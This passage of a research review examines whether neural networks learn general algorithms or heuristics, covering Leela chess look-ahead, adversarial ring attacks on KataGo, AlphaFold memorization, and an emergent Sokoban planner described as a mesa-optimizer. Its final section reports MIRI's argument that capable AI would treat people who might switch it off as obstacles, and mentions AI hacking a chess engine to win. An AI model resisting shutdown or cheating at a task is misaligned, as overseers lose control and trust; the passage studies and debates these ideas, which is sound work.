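Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead (counting each player's turn as a move) and considers more than one line of play. How far and how much it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

Hubinger and colleagues' reasoning suggests that a network trained alongside a hand-written search has less need to develop its own. Leela's network seems to have developed some look-ahead anyway, perhaps because working out a few moves is a good way to predict what the search will choose. This only partly supports the claim that a hard domain favours search within that domain, because looking seven moves ahead in selected positions is much less than a search that works in every position.

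### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, asked whether the network that Jenner and colleagues studied plays the moves its look-ahead finds. They used the logit lens, which switches off what the later layers would add and converts the rest into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped early.

Stopping early makes the network much weaker. In a tournament between versions that used different numbers of layers, the one that stopped after 6 layers was rated 993, and the one that stopped after 11 was rated only slightly higher, at 1082. Ratings then rose faster, reaching 1670 with 14 layers and 2268 with all 15.

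But some of the weaker players solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles", and found 8,648 of them after applying filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, compared with 23,601 solved ones. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles. The right move is usually a check or a capture, while the network plays a quiet move instead in 68 percent of cases. The network's own value estimate is higher for the position after the right move 97 percent of the time.

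Some layer might find the answer by luck, given up to 15 earlier chances, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again mattered far more than unrelated squares. A probe could read the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for solved puzzles. In some forgotten puzzles, look-ahead was present and the right move was still the top choice just before the last layer. When they cut the single connection that Jenner and colleagues had identified, the right move was no longer the top choice in 30 percent of these puzzles. Look-ahead therefore contributed to many of the solutions that the network then discarded.

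The researchers attribute this to the last layers favouring safe play. To measure this preference, they used the formulas an old version of Stockfish uses to score things like king safety. They calculated how much each move changes such a score, then averaged the changes, weighted by a layer's move probabilities. If a layer gives a 70 percent probability to a move that makes its own king safer by 20 points and 30 percent to one that makes it less safe by 40, its preference for king safety is 14 − 12 = +2. Early and middle layers favoured attack, while later layers put more weight on protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats.

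They then pushed the network's internal values in the opposite direction, so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With the most effective push, just before the last layer, the network solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. It solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushes in random directions had much less effect.

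This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the failures, but it is less clear that the push only recovers solutions the network had already found. With the push, the network also solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. The published percentages imply that these made up nearly half of the 519 gains. Most puzzles reward bold moves, so a network pushed toward bold moves will solve more of them whether or not it had already found the answer. Sandmann and colleagues also ran these causal tests on only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several.

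Leela would have learned to play the solutions to the forgotten puzzles if those positions had come up in training. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training data on each puzzle, an average of 93 percent of its visits went to the right move. The positions probably never came up, so the network applied a preference for safe moves that works well in normal games but fails in these positions.

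Lin and colleagues found a similar case in a different Leela network. White can mate in one by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of only 29 percent, against 36 percent for a pawn capture. The cause was White's own pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate. When they switched off the feature that registers this pawn, the probability of the mating move rose to 91 percent. They traced the error to the weight the network puts on defence.

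The last layer adds about 600 points to the network's rating, and its corrections improve the move in most positions, so "override" is a slightly misleading word for what it does. Look-ahead is one of several sources of evidence, which the network combines using weights that suit ordinary games. With enough search, the full program also solves the forgotten puzzles, although the last layer slows this down.

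### Rings of stones

Adversarial testing is a harsher way to look for gaps because it uses another program to find them. Wang and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat one fixed version of KataGo. Their first opponent won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing at such moments, and trained a new opponent.

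The new one learned a better strategy, which is to let KataGo build a large group of stones in a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent gradually surrounds the ring, fills the last empty points beside it and captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it.

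Without search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games to this attack. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost about 97 percent without the passing rule and 96 percent with it. With 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72 percent of 50 games. More search helps, but until the search reaches the capture, it relies on the network's estimates, which rate the ring as safe.

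The attacker is weak enough that human amateurs beat it. Training it took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the research team studied its games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving the program nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. Other people have since used the same method to beat several other Go programs.

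KataGo had failed to learn how to tell whether a large ring-shaped group is in danger. KataGo's developer suggested that its network, which is built from filters that process neighbouring points, had learned a local method for judging whether a group can survive, and that this method breaks down on larger groups. For example, the network might pass a count of the empty points beside the group from each stone to its neighbours. The counts could add up correctly along a line of stones, but in a ring they might come back round and be counted twice. Nobody has shown that KataGo makes this mistake, but Wang and colleagues found that a few components in one late layer react very differently when a single stone breaks the ring.

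### Three attempts at a defence

To counter the attack, KataGo's developer began training the network on rings in December 2022, starting 0.08 percent of training games from positions with the attack under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but a retrained version won 47 percent of games against a May 2023 network with 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks trained this way, along with two other defences. In one, they ran nine rounds in which the attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can connect distant points on the board directly. These are the results of new attacks trained against each defence:

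| Defence | Visits per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same with more positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attacks use rings, but another attack instead sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't take one back, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network with 512 visits, but did less well against deeper search.

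The vision transformer is evidence against the developer's explanation, at least as a complete one. It doesn't depend on local filters, yet it also misjudges rings, even on boards of 11 by 11 points. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the more likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may seldom encounter rings like these, because neither side tries to exploit them. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

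With the defences, KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, and new attacks took more compute or won less often. But a person who understands the trick can defend against all the variants about equally easily, while KataGo had to learn new variants separately.

### A general method with gaps, or many heuristics

If KataGo had a general method for judging groups and had only lacked examples of rings, some training on rings should have fixed the weakness. After nine rounds of training, an opponent could still beat it with a ring that had different stones inside. KataGo seems instead to use a set of heuristics that grows one case at a time, at least when judging whether large groups will survive. Nobody has analysed a Go network as thoroughly as the modular addition network, so KataGo's other judgements may rest on more general rules.

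The chess results are more mixed. Attention heads that follow a knight's move anywhere on the board are reusable parts, and the network's look-ahead combines them to assess sequences of moves it has never seen. But the network weighs those assessments against preferences that only suit normal games, and a pawn that plays no part in a checkmate can stop the network from delivering it.

*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) also found that some parts of what a network learns generalize better than others. A transformer that had learned chess by imitation reliably made legal moves in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted its strategy only partly to Chess960, in which the pieces start in a shuffled order, and Horde, in which one side has a mass of pawns. This weakness was clear against search-based programs, but against people on Lichess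 the transformer played Chess960 almost as well as ordinary chess.

So neither reading fits a whole network. The rules of movement are the same in every position, and the networks seem to have learned them in a general form. There is no known exact rule for judging a position, and for this the networks rely on regularities that hold in the games they trained on. An in-domain general algorithm has to give good answers across the whole domain. KataGo's network doesn't meet that standard, however well it plays against opponents who don't know about the rings.

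## What protein-structure networks have learned

Protein folding, unlike judging Go positions, follows a known principle. A chain of amino acids usually folds into the shape with the lowest free energy, which is roughly the most stable one. A network that learned to calculate this energy would have a rule for its whole domain. AlphaFold predicts most protein shapes very accurately, but researchers disagree about whether it uses something like that rule or reproduces structures from its training data.

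### From a sequence to a shape

Experimenters need months or years to determine the structure of one protein. By 2021, they had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) described the second version of DeepMind's system. Its main training data was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures determined by experiment.

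*Starting at Go* recounts how, by around 2010, researchers had turned to statistics about evolution because simulating the physics directly had proved too hard. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over time, even if they are far apart in the chain. Suppose a positively charged amino acid at position 12 attracts a negatively charged one at position 57. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other, and the protein may not work properly until another mutation makes position 57 positive. Suppose also that half of the protein's evolutionary relatives have the first arrangement and half have the reverse. Recording both positions then takes one bit per relative, the same as recording either one alone, because each determines the other. This redundancy suggests that the two positions touch.

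AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's sequence, an alignment of related sequences from large databases, and sometimes the known structures of a few relatives, called templates. It then works as follows:

1. It builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and uses the alignment to fill in how each pair is related.
2. It updates each entry using the other pairs that involve the same amino acids. Distances have to fit together, so if A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 5 from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre.)
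3. After 48 blocks of such updates, another part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point and moves and rotates them into a three-dimensional structure.
4. The network takes this result as an extra input and repeats the process a few times.

In 2020, DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind assessment that uses unpublished structures. Its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Jumper and colleagues also tested it on 3,144 protein chains newer than its training data, excluding those with a close match in that data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so AlphaFold does far more than look up stored structures.

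*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) extended structure prediction to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, ions and small molecules. AlphaFold 3 starts from random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. It beat strong specialized tools in all but one category and got better at predicting proteins alone. This domain is much wider, but every problem in it is still to predict where atoms go.

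### A learned energy function

Older programs such as Rosetta search for the shape with the lowest energy, using an energy formula that people designed. The formula is imprecise, and the number of possible shapes is enormous. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, proposed that AlphaFold 2 has learned a good approximate energy function but can't search all those shapes by itself. In their account, the alignment leads the network to roughly the right shape, and the later layers make small adjustments that lower the learned energy.

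Jumper and colleagues had suspected a similar division of labour. AlphaFold's accuracy drops sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, but adding more beyond about 100 helps very little. One would expect this if the network needs related sequences only to find a starting point.

If this is right, AlphaFold should be able to recognize a good structure without any relatives, even when it can't produce one. Roney and Ovchinnikov tested this with decoys, which are candidate structures of varying quality for a protein whose real structure is known. They gave AlphaFold the protein's sequence and put a decoy in the place meant for a template. They blanked out the sequence that went with the decoy and hid most of its side chains (the parts that differ between amino acids), so that it couldn't give the sequence away. AlphaFold returned a structure and two estimates of its own accuracy,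 which they combined into a score:

score = local confidence × overall confidence × similarity between AlphaFold's structure and the decoy

If the two confidences are 0.9 and 0.8 and the similarity is 0.95, the score is their product, about 0.68. The similarity matters because AlphaFold may change a bad decoy into a better structure and then assign high confidence to the improved version.

They did this for 133 proteins with thousands of decoys each. In the results below, quality means similarity to the real structure, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match:

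| Method | Rank correlation between score and quality | Average quality of the top-ranked decoy |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, without relatives | 0.925 | 0.933 |
| DeepAccNet, a network built to judge structures | 0.831 | 0.917 |
| Rosetta's energy formula | 0.760 | 0.901 |

AlphaFold's predictions for these proteins had an average quality of just 0.408 when it was given neither related sequences nor a decoy structure, so it could identify good structures that it could not find on its own.

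AlphaFold may have trained on some of those 133 proteins, so the result could partly reflect memorization. But Roney and Ovchinnikov repeated the test on CASP14 proteins, whose structures came out after AlphaFold's training data ended, and it selected better decoys than any method entered in that part of the assessment. They also linked two copies of AlphaFold, one to propose structures and one to score them, and adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins, while some searches got stuck on poor structures, and both outcomes fit the idea that search is the bottleneck.

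"Energy" here loosely means a function whose best value is near the real structure and which generally tracks how likely a sequence is to take a given shape. A network could have such a function without representing any physical force, since knowing what real proteins tend to look like might be enough to reject a bad decoy. Proteins with two real structures are a harder test than decoys.

### Proteins with two folds

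Most proteins have one basic fold, but perhaps 4 to 5 percent can switch between two (Lee and Porter, 2026, *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*). For example, one end of the bacterial protein RfaH is a bundle of helices that rearranges into a flat sheet when the protein binds to its partners.

*AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) tested AlphaFold on 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Both folds of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data, and most were probably in AlphaFold 3's. The researchers generated over 280,000 predicted structures, using both versions and several methods to vary the predictions, and found both folds for 32 of the proteins (35 percent). For seven proteins outside the training data, about 280,000 more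 predictions produced only one success. This one-in-seven rate is very rough, because five of the seven proteins are relatives of RfaH and one may not switch folds at all.

Missing evidence in the alignments explains only some of these failures. An earlier analysis had found signs of both folds in the alignments for 56 of the 92 proteins, but AlphaFold 2 still missed one of the folds in 35 of those 56. Its confidence was also misleading. With the most successful sampling method, about 30 percent of all predictions matched neither real fold, compared with nearly 70 percent of the highest-ranked predictions.

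Chakravarty and colleagues also applied Roney and Ovchinnikov's ranking method to the pairs of folds. It picked the more stable fold half the time, which is no better than chance. AlphaFold could still have learned an energy function. If a modest change in a protein's surroundings can make it switch folds, the two folds must have similar energies, so telling them apart takes much more precision than rejecting a bad decoy. The misplaced confidence is harder to reconcile with a learned energy function, because in those cases AlphaFold favored structures that no experiment has found.

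The clearest sign of memorization comes from the part of RfaH that switches between two folds. On its own, this part folds into a sheet. Researchers gave AlphaFold 2 only this part's sequence, without related sequences, and ran the network for a single pass. All 25 predictions were helical, like the structure of the whole protein that AlphaFold 2 had probably trained on. When they gave it the whole protein and an alignment of related sequences, the first pass correctly predicted the sheet from the alignment, but later passes turned it into helices.

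AlphaFold can also apply a memorized structure to the wrong protein. The human protein BCCIPα shares 80 percent of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a very different structure. AlphaFold often predicted BCCIPβ's structure for BCCIPα and never predicted the structure found by experiment. The experimenters determined that structure while BCCIPα was attached to another protein, however, so AlphaFold's prediction could still be right for BCCIPα alone.

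### Retraining without the second fold

A better test for memorization is to leave a structure out of the training data and see whether the network can still predict it. Bryant and Noé had already trained a suitable network, CFold, which has AlphaFold 2's architecture. They left alternative structures of the same protein out of its training data.

Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, ran CFold on eight proteins that switch between two folds. CFold's training data included the main fold of all eight but the second fold of only one. They generated 1,300 to 4,300 structures per protein. CFold found all the folds it had trained on, but it found only one of the seven it hadn't trained on accurately and with high confidence. By Bryant and Noé's stricter standard, it found none of the seven. AlphaFold 2, which had probably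 trained on both folds of each protein, can predict both for seven of the eight.

CFold also had less training data, so AlphaFold 2 may have learned broader principles that CFold missed. Schafer and Porter doubt this, because the same architecture works nearly as well when trained on 10,000 structures as on over 100,000, and CFold had more than 50,000. But that comparison concerns overall accuracy, and unusual folds might need more examples than typical ones.

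CFold does much better when a protein changes less drastically. Lee and Porter report that it correctly predicted 57 percent of the alternative structures in Bryant and Noé's own tests. The successes involved small or moderate changes, such as two parts of a protein shifting position. Such changes often leave most contacts between amino acids in place, so the same alignment can support both structures. This suggests that the network can use evolutionary evidence to predict some structures it has never trained on.

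Researchers still dispute the role of that evidence in fold switching. Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue that AlphaFold can infer second folds from small groups of similar relatives. For RfaH and another protein, 12 of their 345 groups led AlphaFold 2 to a real fold at least half the time. It succeeded less often when they shuffled the alignments in a way that should destroy the correlations between positions. Lee and Porter gave the same 12 groups to CFold, and none of its 1,200 predictions matched experiments. Both sides could be partly right, since the correlations may help AlphaFold 2 select a fold it has already stored. Porter is an author of all three fold-switching papers discussed here, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories would be.

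Lee and Porter also describe recent work showing that changing one to three amino acids can make AlphaFold predict the other fold, though the new prediction doesn't always match what the real protein does. The memorization might therefore rely on a heuristic that certain amino acids in certain positions usually go with a certain fold.

### Binding sites that should repel

Energy also determines whether a small molecule, or ligand, will stay in a protein's pocket. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered such pockets so that the ligand should no longer fit. They tested AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1, which are co-folding models that predict the protein and the ligand together.

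One of the proteins, CDK2, binds ATP, a negatively charged molecule that supplies energy in cells. Masters and colleagues changed the 11 amino acids that touch it in three different ways. They also ran physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would really stay in the altered pocket:

| Change to the pocket | Expected effect | Probability that ATP stays bound in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.61 |
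| All 11 become glycine, the smallest amino acid | Removes the side chains that hold ATP | 0.42 |
| All 11 become phenylalanine, which is bulky | Fills the pocket | 0.00 |
| Each becomes an amino acid of very different size and polarity | Changes the pocket's shape and chemistry | 0.00 |

The networks kept placing ATP in or near the original pocket after each of the three changes, sometimes with its atoms overlapping the protein's. The glycine test is weaker evidence of a mistake, because ATP can still bind to that version of the protein fairly often. The networks were clearly wrong about the other two changes.

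The same thing happened with MEK1, a protein that none of the networks had trained on. Three of the four left the ligand almost where it had been, and the fourth had not placed it correctly even in the original protein. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand complexes. It kept more than half of its originally correct placements after each kind of change.

The networks did respond to some changes in the ligand. When the researchers added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which removes its ability to form hydrogen bonds, Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket immediately and AlphaFold 3 gradually. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged part with increasingly positive groups, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved it partway out, but the other two hardly moved it.

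Masters and colleagues suggest a reason for the errors. A database search probably still returns the same relatives and templates after 11 changes to CDK2, so most of the network's evidence is unchanged. Nearly every natural protein that resembles CDK2 this closely presumably binds ATP in the same place. A network that relies on this pattern will do well on natural proteins but fail on proteins designed to break the pattern, much as KataGo's evaluation of groups fails when they form rings.

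### Checking the energetics directly

*An Evaluation of Biomolecular Energetics Learned by AlphaFold* (2025) examined ordinary predictions, covering more than 3.4 million interactions within 3,939 structures, and found that AlphaFold 2 and 3 capture basic energetic principles. But both have systematic biases and pair nearly a third of interacting side chains with the wrong partner. Repeated predictions from AlphaFold 3 also failed to reproduce the range of shapes that experiments find for the same protein.

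Abramson and colleagues had themselves reported related problems with AlphaFold 3. In one benchmark, 4.4 percent of its predictions gave part of a molecule the wrong handedness, like a left glove in place of a right one. It also occasionally puts atoms on top of each other, which any realistic energy function would penalize heavily.

AlphaFold seems to have learned a rough approximation that works best for the overall shape of a natural protein. Roney and Ovchinnikov's results are good evidence for this. But the approximation is too coarse to choose between two real folds, and when remembered structures or familiar binding sites conflict with the chemistry, AlphaFold's predictions follow them instead.

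### How much memorization matters for compression

We would expect a good compressor to memorize some of its data. If a rule covers most of the data, the shortest description is often that rule plus a list of exceptions. AlphaFold may have stored RfaH's helical structure as one of those exceptions, but it is still accurate on thousands of proteins it never trained on.

A bigger problem with using AlphaFold as an example of compression is that it gets so much information from outside the network. A Go network receives only the stones on the board, while AlphaFold 2 can draw on a database of 2.2 billion protein sequences. When Jumper and colleagues removed two of its sequence databases, average accuracy on the CASP14 proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins were hardly affected, but a few lost more than 20 points. The network has mainly compressed the relation between families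 of sequences and their structures. The designers also built in some of the geometry, such as the updates that make distances consistent with one another.

The training objective did little to reward learning more physics than this. Jumper and colleagues explain that AlphaFold 2 learns to produce the structure most likely to appear in the Protein Data Bank. A network can predict these structures very well while missing most second folds, just as the networks that fitted ellipses to orbits predicted the planets' motion well without Newton's law. AlphaFold is therefore strong evidence that a network can find regularities across a vast domain, but weak evidence that it will find the deepest law behind them. It falls short of a general algorithm for folding, which would give good answers across the whole domain, but it comes close for the main structures of natural proteins with many relatives.

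### Optimization without action

The first AlphaFold, from 2018, contained an explicit optimizer. According to *Before and after AlphaFold2*, the network predicted the distances between a protein's amino acids, and the program turned these predictions into an energy-like score specific to that protein. It then adjusted the structure step by step to improve the score. People had programmed this search, as they had programmed AlphaZero's.

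AlphaFold 2 produces a protein's structure within its network. If Roney and Ovchinnikov are right that the later layers reduce a learned energy, training has produced a search inside the network, which arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a learned optimizer. Jumper and colleagues found some support for this when they converted the network's internal values into a structure after every block. The structures improved steadily, and for one difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network rearranged the pieces for many blocks before it reached a good structure. But layers that each use heuristics to correct the previous layer's output could produce the same pattern.

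Any optimizer inside AlphaFold would only improve a description of a molecule. AlphaFold's prediction has no effect on the protein, and training compared each prediction with a structure that was already fixed. AlphaZero, by contrast, makes moves that change the position it faces next, and its training depended on who won. AlphaFold does receive its own output again, but only to refine the same prediction. It never has to choose an action based on what the action will cause, so its success doesn't imply that it has a goal in the world. The task also doesn't require it to reason about anything except how molecules are arranged.

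People can build a goal-directed process around AlphaFold. Roney and Ovchinnikov used it to design proteins by choosing a target shape and adjusting a sequence until the predicted distances matched that shape. On average, 29.1 percent of the amino acids in their designs matched those in the natural protein with that shape, about the same rate as energy-based design methods like Rosetta. The researchers supplied the goal and the procedure for pursuing it, while AlphaFold supplied the predictions, a division much like the one between AIXI's planner and its predictor.

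## Whether planning inside one domain is agency

AlphaZero searches for good moves but can only play one game, while Drexler's imagined translator would have great breadth and no goals. So neither skill nor breadth is enough to tell us whether a system is an agent. People also mean different things by "agency", which covers at least five properties that can come apart:

- The system chooses its outputs for their consequences.
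- It represents an objective internally and uses it to compare options.
- It is retargetable, so it pursues a different goal when someone gives it one.
- Its model of the world includes the system itself, as something people can change or switch off.
- It keeps its goals from one task to the next.

Four familiar kinds of system score very differently on these:

| | Chess program with search | AlphaFold | Route planner | Language-model agent with tools |
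|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses outputs for consequences | Yes, within the game | No | Yes, by travel time | Often |
| Represents an objective | Yes | Arguably, a learned energy | Yes | In its instructions; unclear inside the network |
| Retargetable | Only with new code or training | No | Yes, to any destination | Yes, very widely |
| Models itself | No | No | No | Partly |
| Keeps goals between tasks | No | No | No | Only with lasting memory |

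The chess program has the same aim in every game, but it does nothing to pursue it between games. The last column is the least certain. A language-model agent can run commands or browse the web, see the results and decide what to do next. It has also read a great deal about AI systems, so it can describe itself to some extent. But Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) consider it unresolved whether such agents optimize a goal internally. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, they studied a much smaller network and believe they have an answer for it.

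### A learned planner that researchers can read

The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good. The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. It has three layers of memory, each laid out as a grid like the board, and it runs through them three times before every move.

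Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a system plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by their predicted consequences, and acts on the result. They trained simple probes to predict, from the network's memory at each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so the network must have computed much of the answer.

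The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, form routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some puzzles, the network starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked and replaces it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for the first five steps, the plans became more accurate, and the network solved some puzzles it otherwise failed.

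They then edited the network's plans in puzzles designed to have a short route and a long one. They marked the squares on the short route as "never" and pointed the first square of the long route along that route. With these edits in the last layer, the player took the long route 98.8 percent of the time, compared with 27.8 percent for random edits of similar size. Equivalent edits to a box's route worked 80.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.1 percent for random edits. This is stronger evidence of planning than the look-ahead found in chess networks, because the researchers could rewrite a plan and watch the network carry out the new one.

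Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how a network of the same design builds its plans. Its memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, and 59 of them hold parts of the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "down" channel means that a box on that square will move down. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

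The plan develops like this:

1. Filters that detect boxes and targets mark the first few squares of possible routes beside them.
2. Other small filters extend each route one square at a time. A "down" mark produces another in the square below it, and weaker filters allow turns.
3. Walls produce negative values. The same filters carry these back along the route and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
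4. Where two directions compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

To test the third step, the researchers found moments when a negative value was erasing a route and made that value positive. In channels that store moves far in the future, the route then survived 85.1 percent of the time. In one puzzle, the network then planned a route through a wall. In channels that store moves in the near future, the route survived only 48.9 percent of the time, perhaps because negative values have other uses there.

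The filters in the second step encode how each action changes a position, so the network learned part of a model of the game, although nobody programmed one. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and filters in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points.

### Why the plan fades on larger boards

The network trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares. It can solve some larger ones, but it solves one puzzle at 20 by 20 and fails on the same puzzle at 30 by 30. Although the filters are the same everywhere on the board, the values get weaker as the route gets longer, which limits how far the filters can extend it. If each step passed on 90 percent of the value, 35 percent would be left after 10 squares and only 1.5 percent after 40. Boxes and targets were never very far apart in training, so the filters only had to be strong enough for short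 distances.

Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2. The network then solved the same puzzle on boards of up to 40 by 40 squares, though its plans still faded on much larger ones. (The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows a plan looping at 1.4.) In the example above, a factor of 1.1 would pass on 99 percent of the value at each step and leave 67 percent after 40 squares. A factor of 1.4 would make the value grow with every step, so bad routes would never fade.

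So this planner isn't fully general even for Sokoban. But it is closer to a general method than KataGo's judgement of large groups, because changing one number fixed many of the planner's failures. KataGo had to learn new variants of the ring attack separately.

### What the Sokoban network optimizes

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that they have found an agentic mesa-optimizer, a network that pursues a goal through its own internal search. They argue that the values in the path channels also work as a score for each route, and that this score differs from the training reward. The training reward subtracted 0.1 points per move, which should favour short routes, but the channels don't record a route's length.

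In one experiment, the researchers set up a puzzle with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and started the network's memory with both routes two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares to go and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter. It therefore seems to prefer whichever route connects first, or connects more strongly if there is a tie. In ordinary puzzles that is usually the shorter route, so learning the exact objective would have improved the network's training performance very little. This is a harmless example of the same kind of failure as the agent that learned to find red things when its designers wanted it to find doors.

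The network plausibly has the first two parts of agency, though its objective is spread across many filters. It is retargetable only in the way a maze solver is. It plans new routes if someone moves the targets, but nobody can ask it to keep the boxes off them. Its plans include the player's moves, but the player is just a piece on the board, and the network has no information about the computer it runs on. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment. This network was well suited to Sokoban because its memory has the same layout as the board.

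### Steering a chessboard and steering the world

The Sokoban network wants its boxes on the targets, by the definition that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) use. They argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers the world toward certain outcomes, whether or not it feels anything. Soares applies this to chess in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. A program that wins however its opponent plays is steering the board toward checkmate as though that were its goal. He thinks that an AI's ability to do long tasks and its tendency to behave as if it wants things are more or less the same thing.

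MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction for general readers, describes the chess program Stockfish in similar terms. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent, and if something blocks its plan, it immediately finds another. MIRI grants that this doesn't make Stockfish a superintelligence, but considers goal-oriented behaviour "very close to necessary" for one. Long projects in a complicated world keep running into obstacles, so a system that completes them needs the skill to get around obstacles and a disposition to keep trying. *The Road to Wanting*, from the same supplement, similarly argues that animals did better in evolution with general strategies that worked against many kinds of obstacle.

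MIRI then argues that for such a system, people who might switch it off or change its goal are obstacles too.

*Chess bots do not have goals*, an essay responding to *The Problem*, objects to the starting point. A chess program doesn't look for more games to win or try to frustrate its opponent. If the opponent makes an illegal move, it doesn't respond with one of its own. Describing the program as "trying to win" predicts only which legal moves it will choose. Many different goals would produce the same legal moves, and only a few of them would look like trying to win in the wider world.

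Suppose one chess program picks the legal move most likely to win, while another would do anything to win, including bribing the opponent. If both can only output legal moves, they play identically, so training on chess can't favour the second for its results. It should favour the first because, according to the essay, any part of the network that considers the real world wastes computing power. Pressure for a short description also favours the first, since the second would need to know about money and people.

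A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* replied that, as far as they knew, nobody at MIRI thought enough training would make a chess program dangerous. The staff member thought chess programs are safe because they have very few possible outputs, "not because they aren't pursuing goals". The chess example, as the staff member recalled, was there to answer the common objections that AI will never be better than humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue goals robustly over a long time.

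Both sides agree that a chess program is harmless and that it behaves within the game as if it had a goal, but they disagree about why it is harmless. The essay attributes this to narrow training, and its author expects that even a language model trained to play chess well would not come to want to win. But a language model can be instructed to win, and it can do more than make legal moves. *ASI will likely be misaligned* points out that a general system told to play chess could hack the engine it is playing against, and links to a news report about AI cheating at chess. The critics are right that a goal defined only over board positions gives a system no reason to act outside the game. This gives little reassurance that general systems are safe, because they can receive goals that concern the world outside the board.

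A reader who replied to *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* questioned a different step. A system, such as a route planner, may be very good at working out which action would produce the most X without wanting X, because it might answer just as well if someone asked about Y. MIRI could answer that long tasks also require persistence, but persistence until a task is finished doesn't imply a goal that outlasts it. Ruthenis's argument has the same gap. Stockfish, for example, keeps trying to win until the game ends and then does nothing. The gap matters less as tasks get longer. *ASI will likely be misaligned* considers an AI that runs for a year and can write to its memory unsupervised, and concludes that we could describe it very well as having goals.

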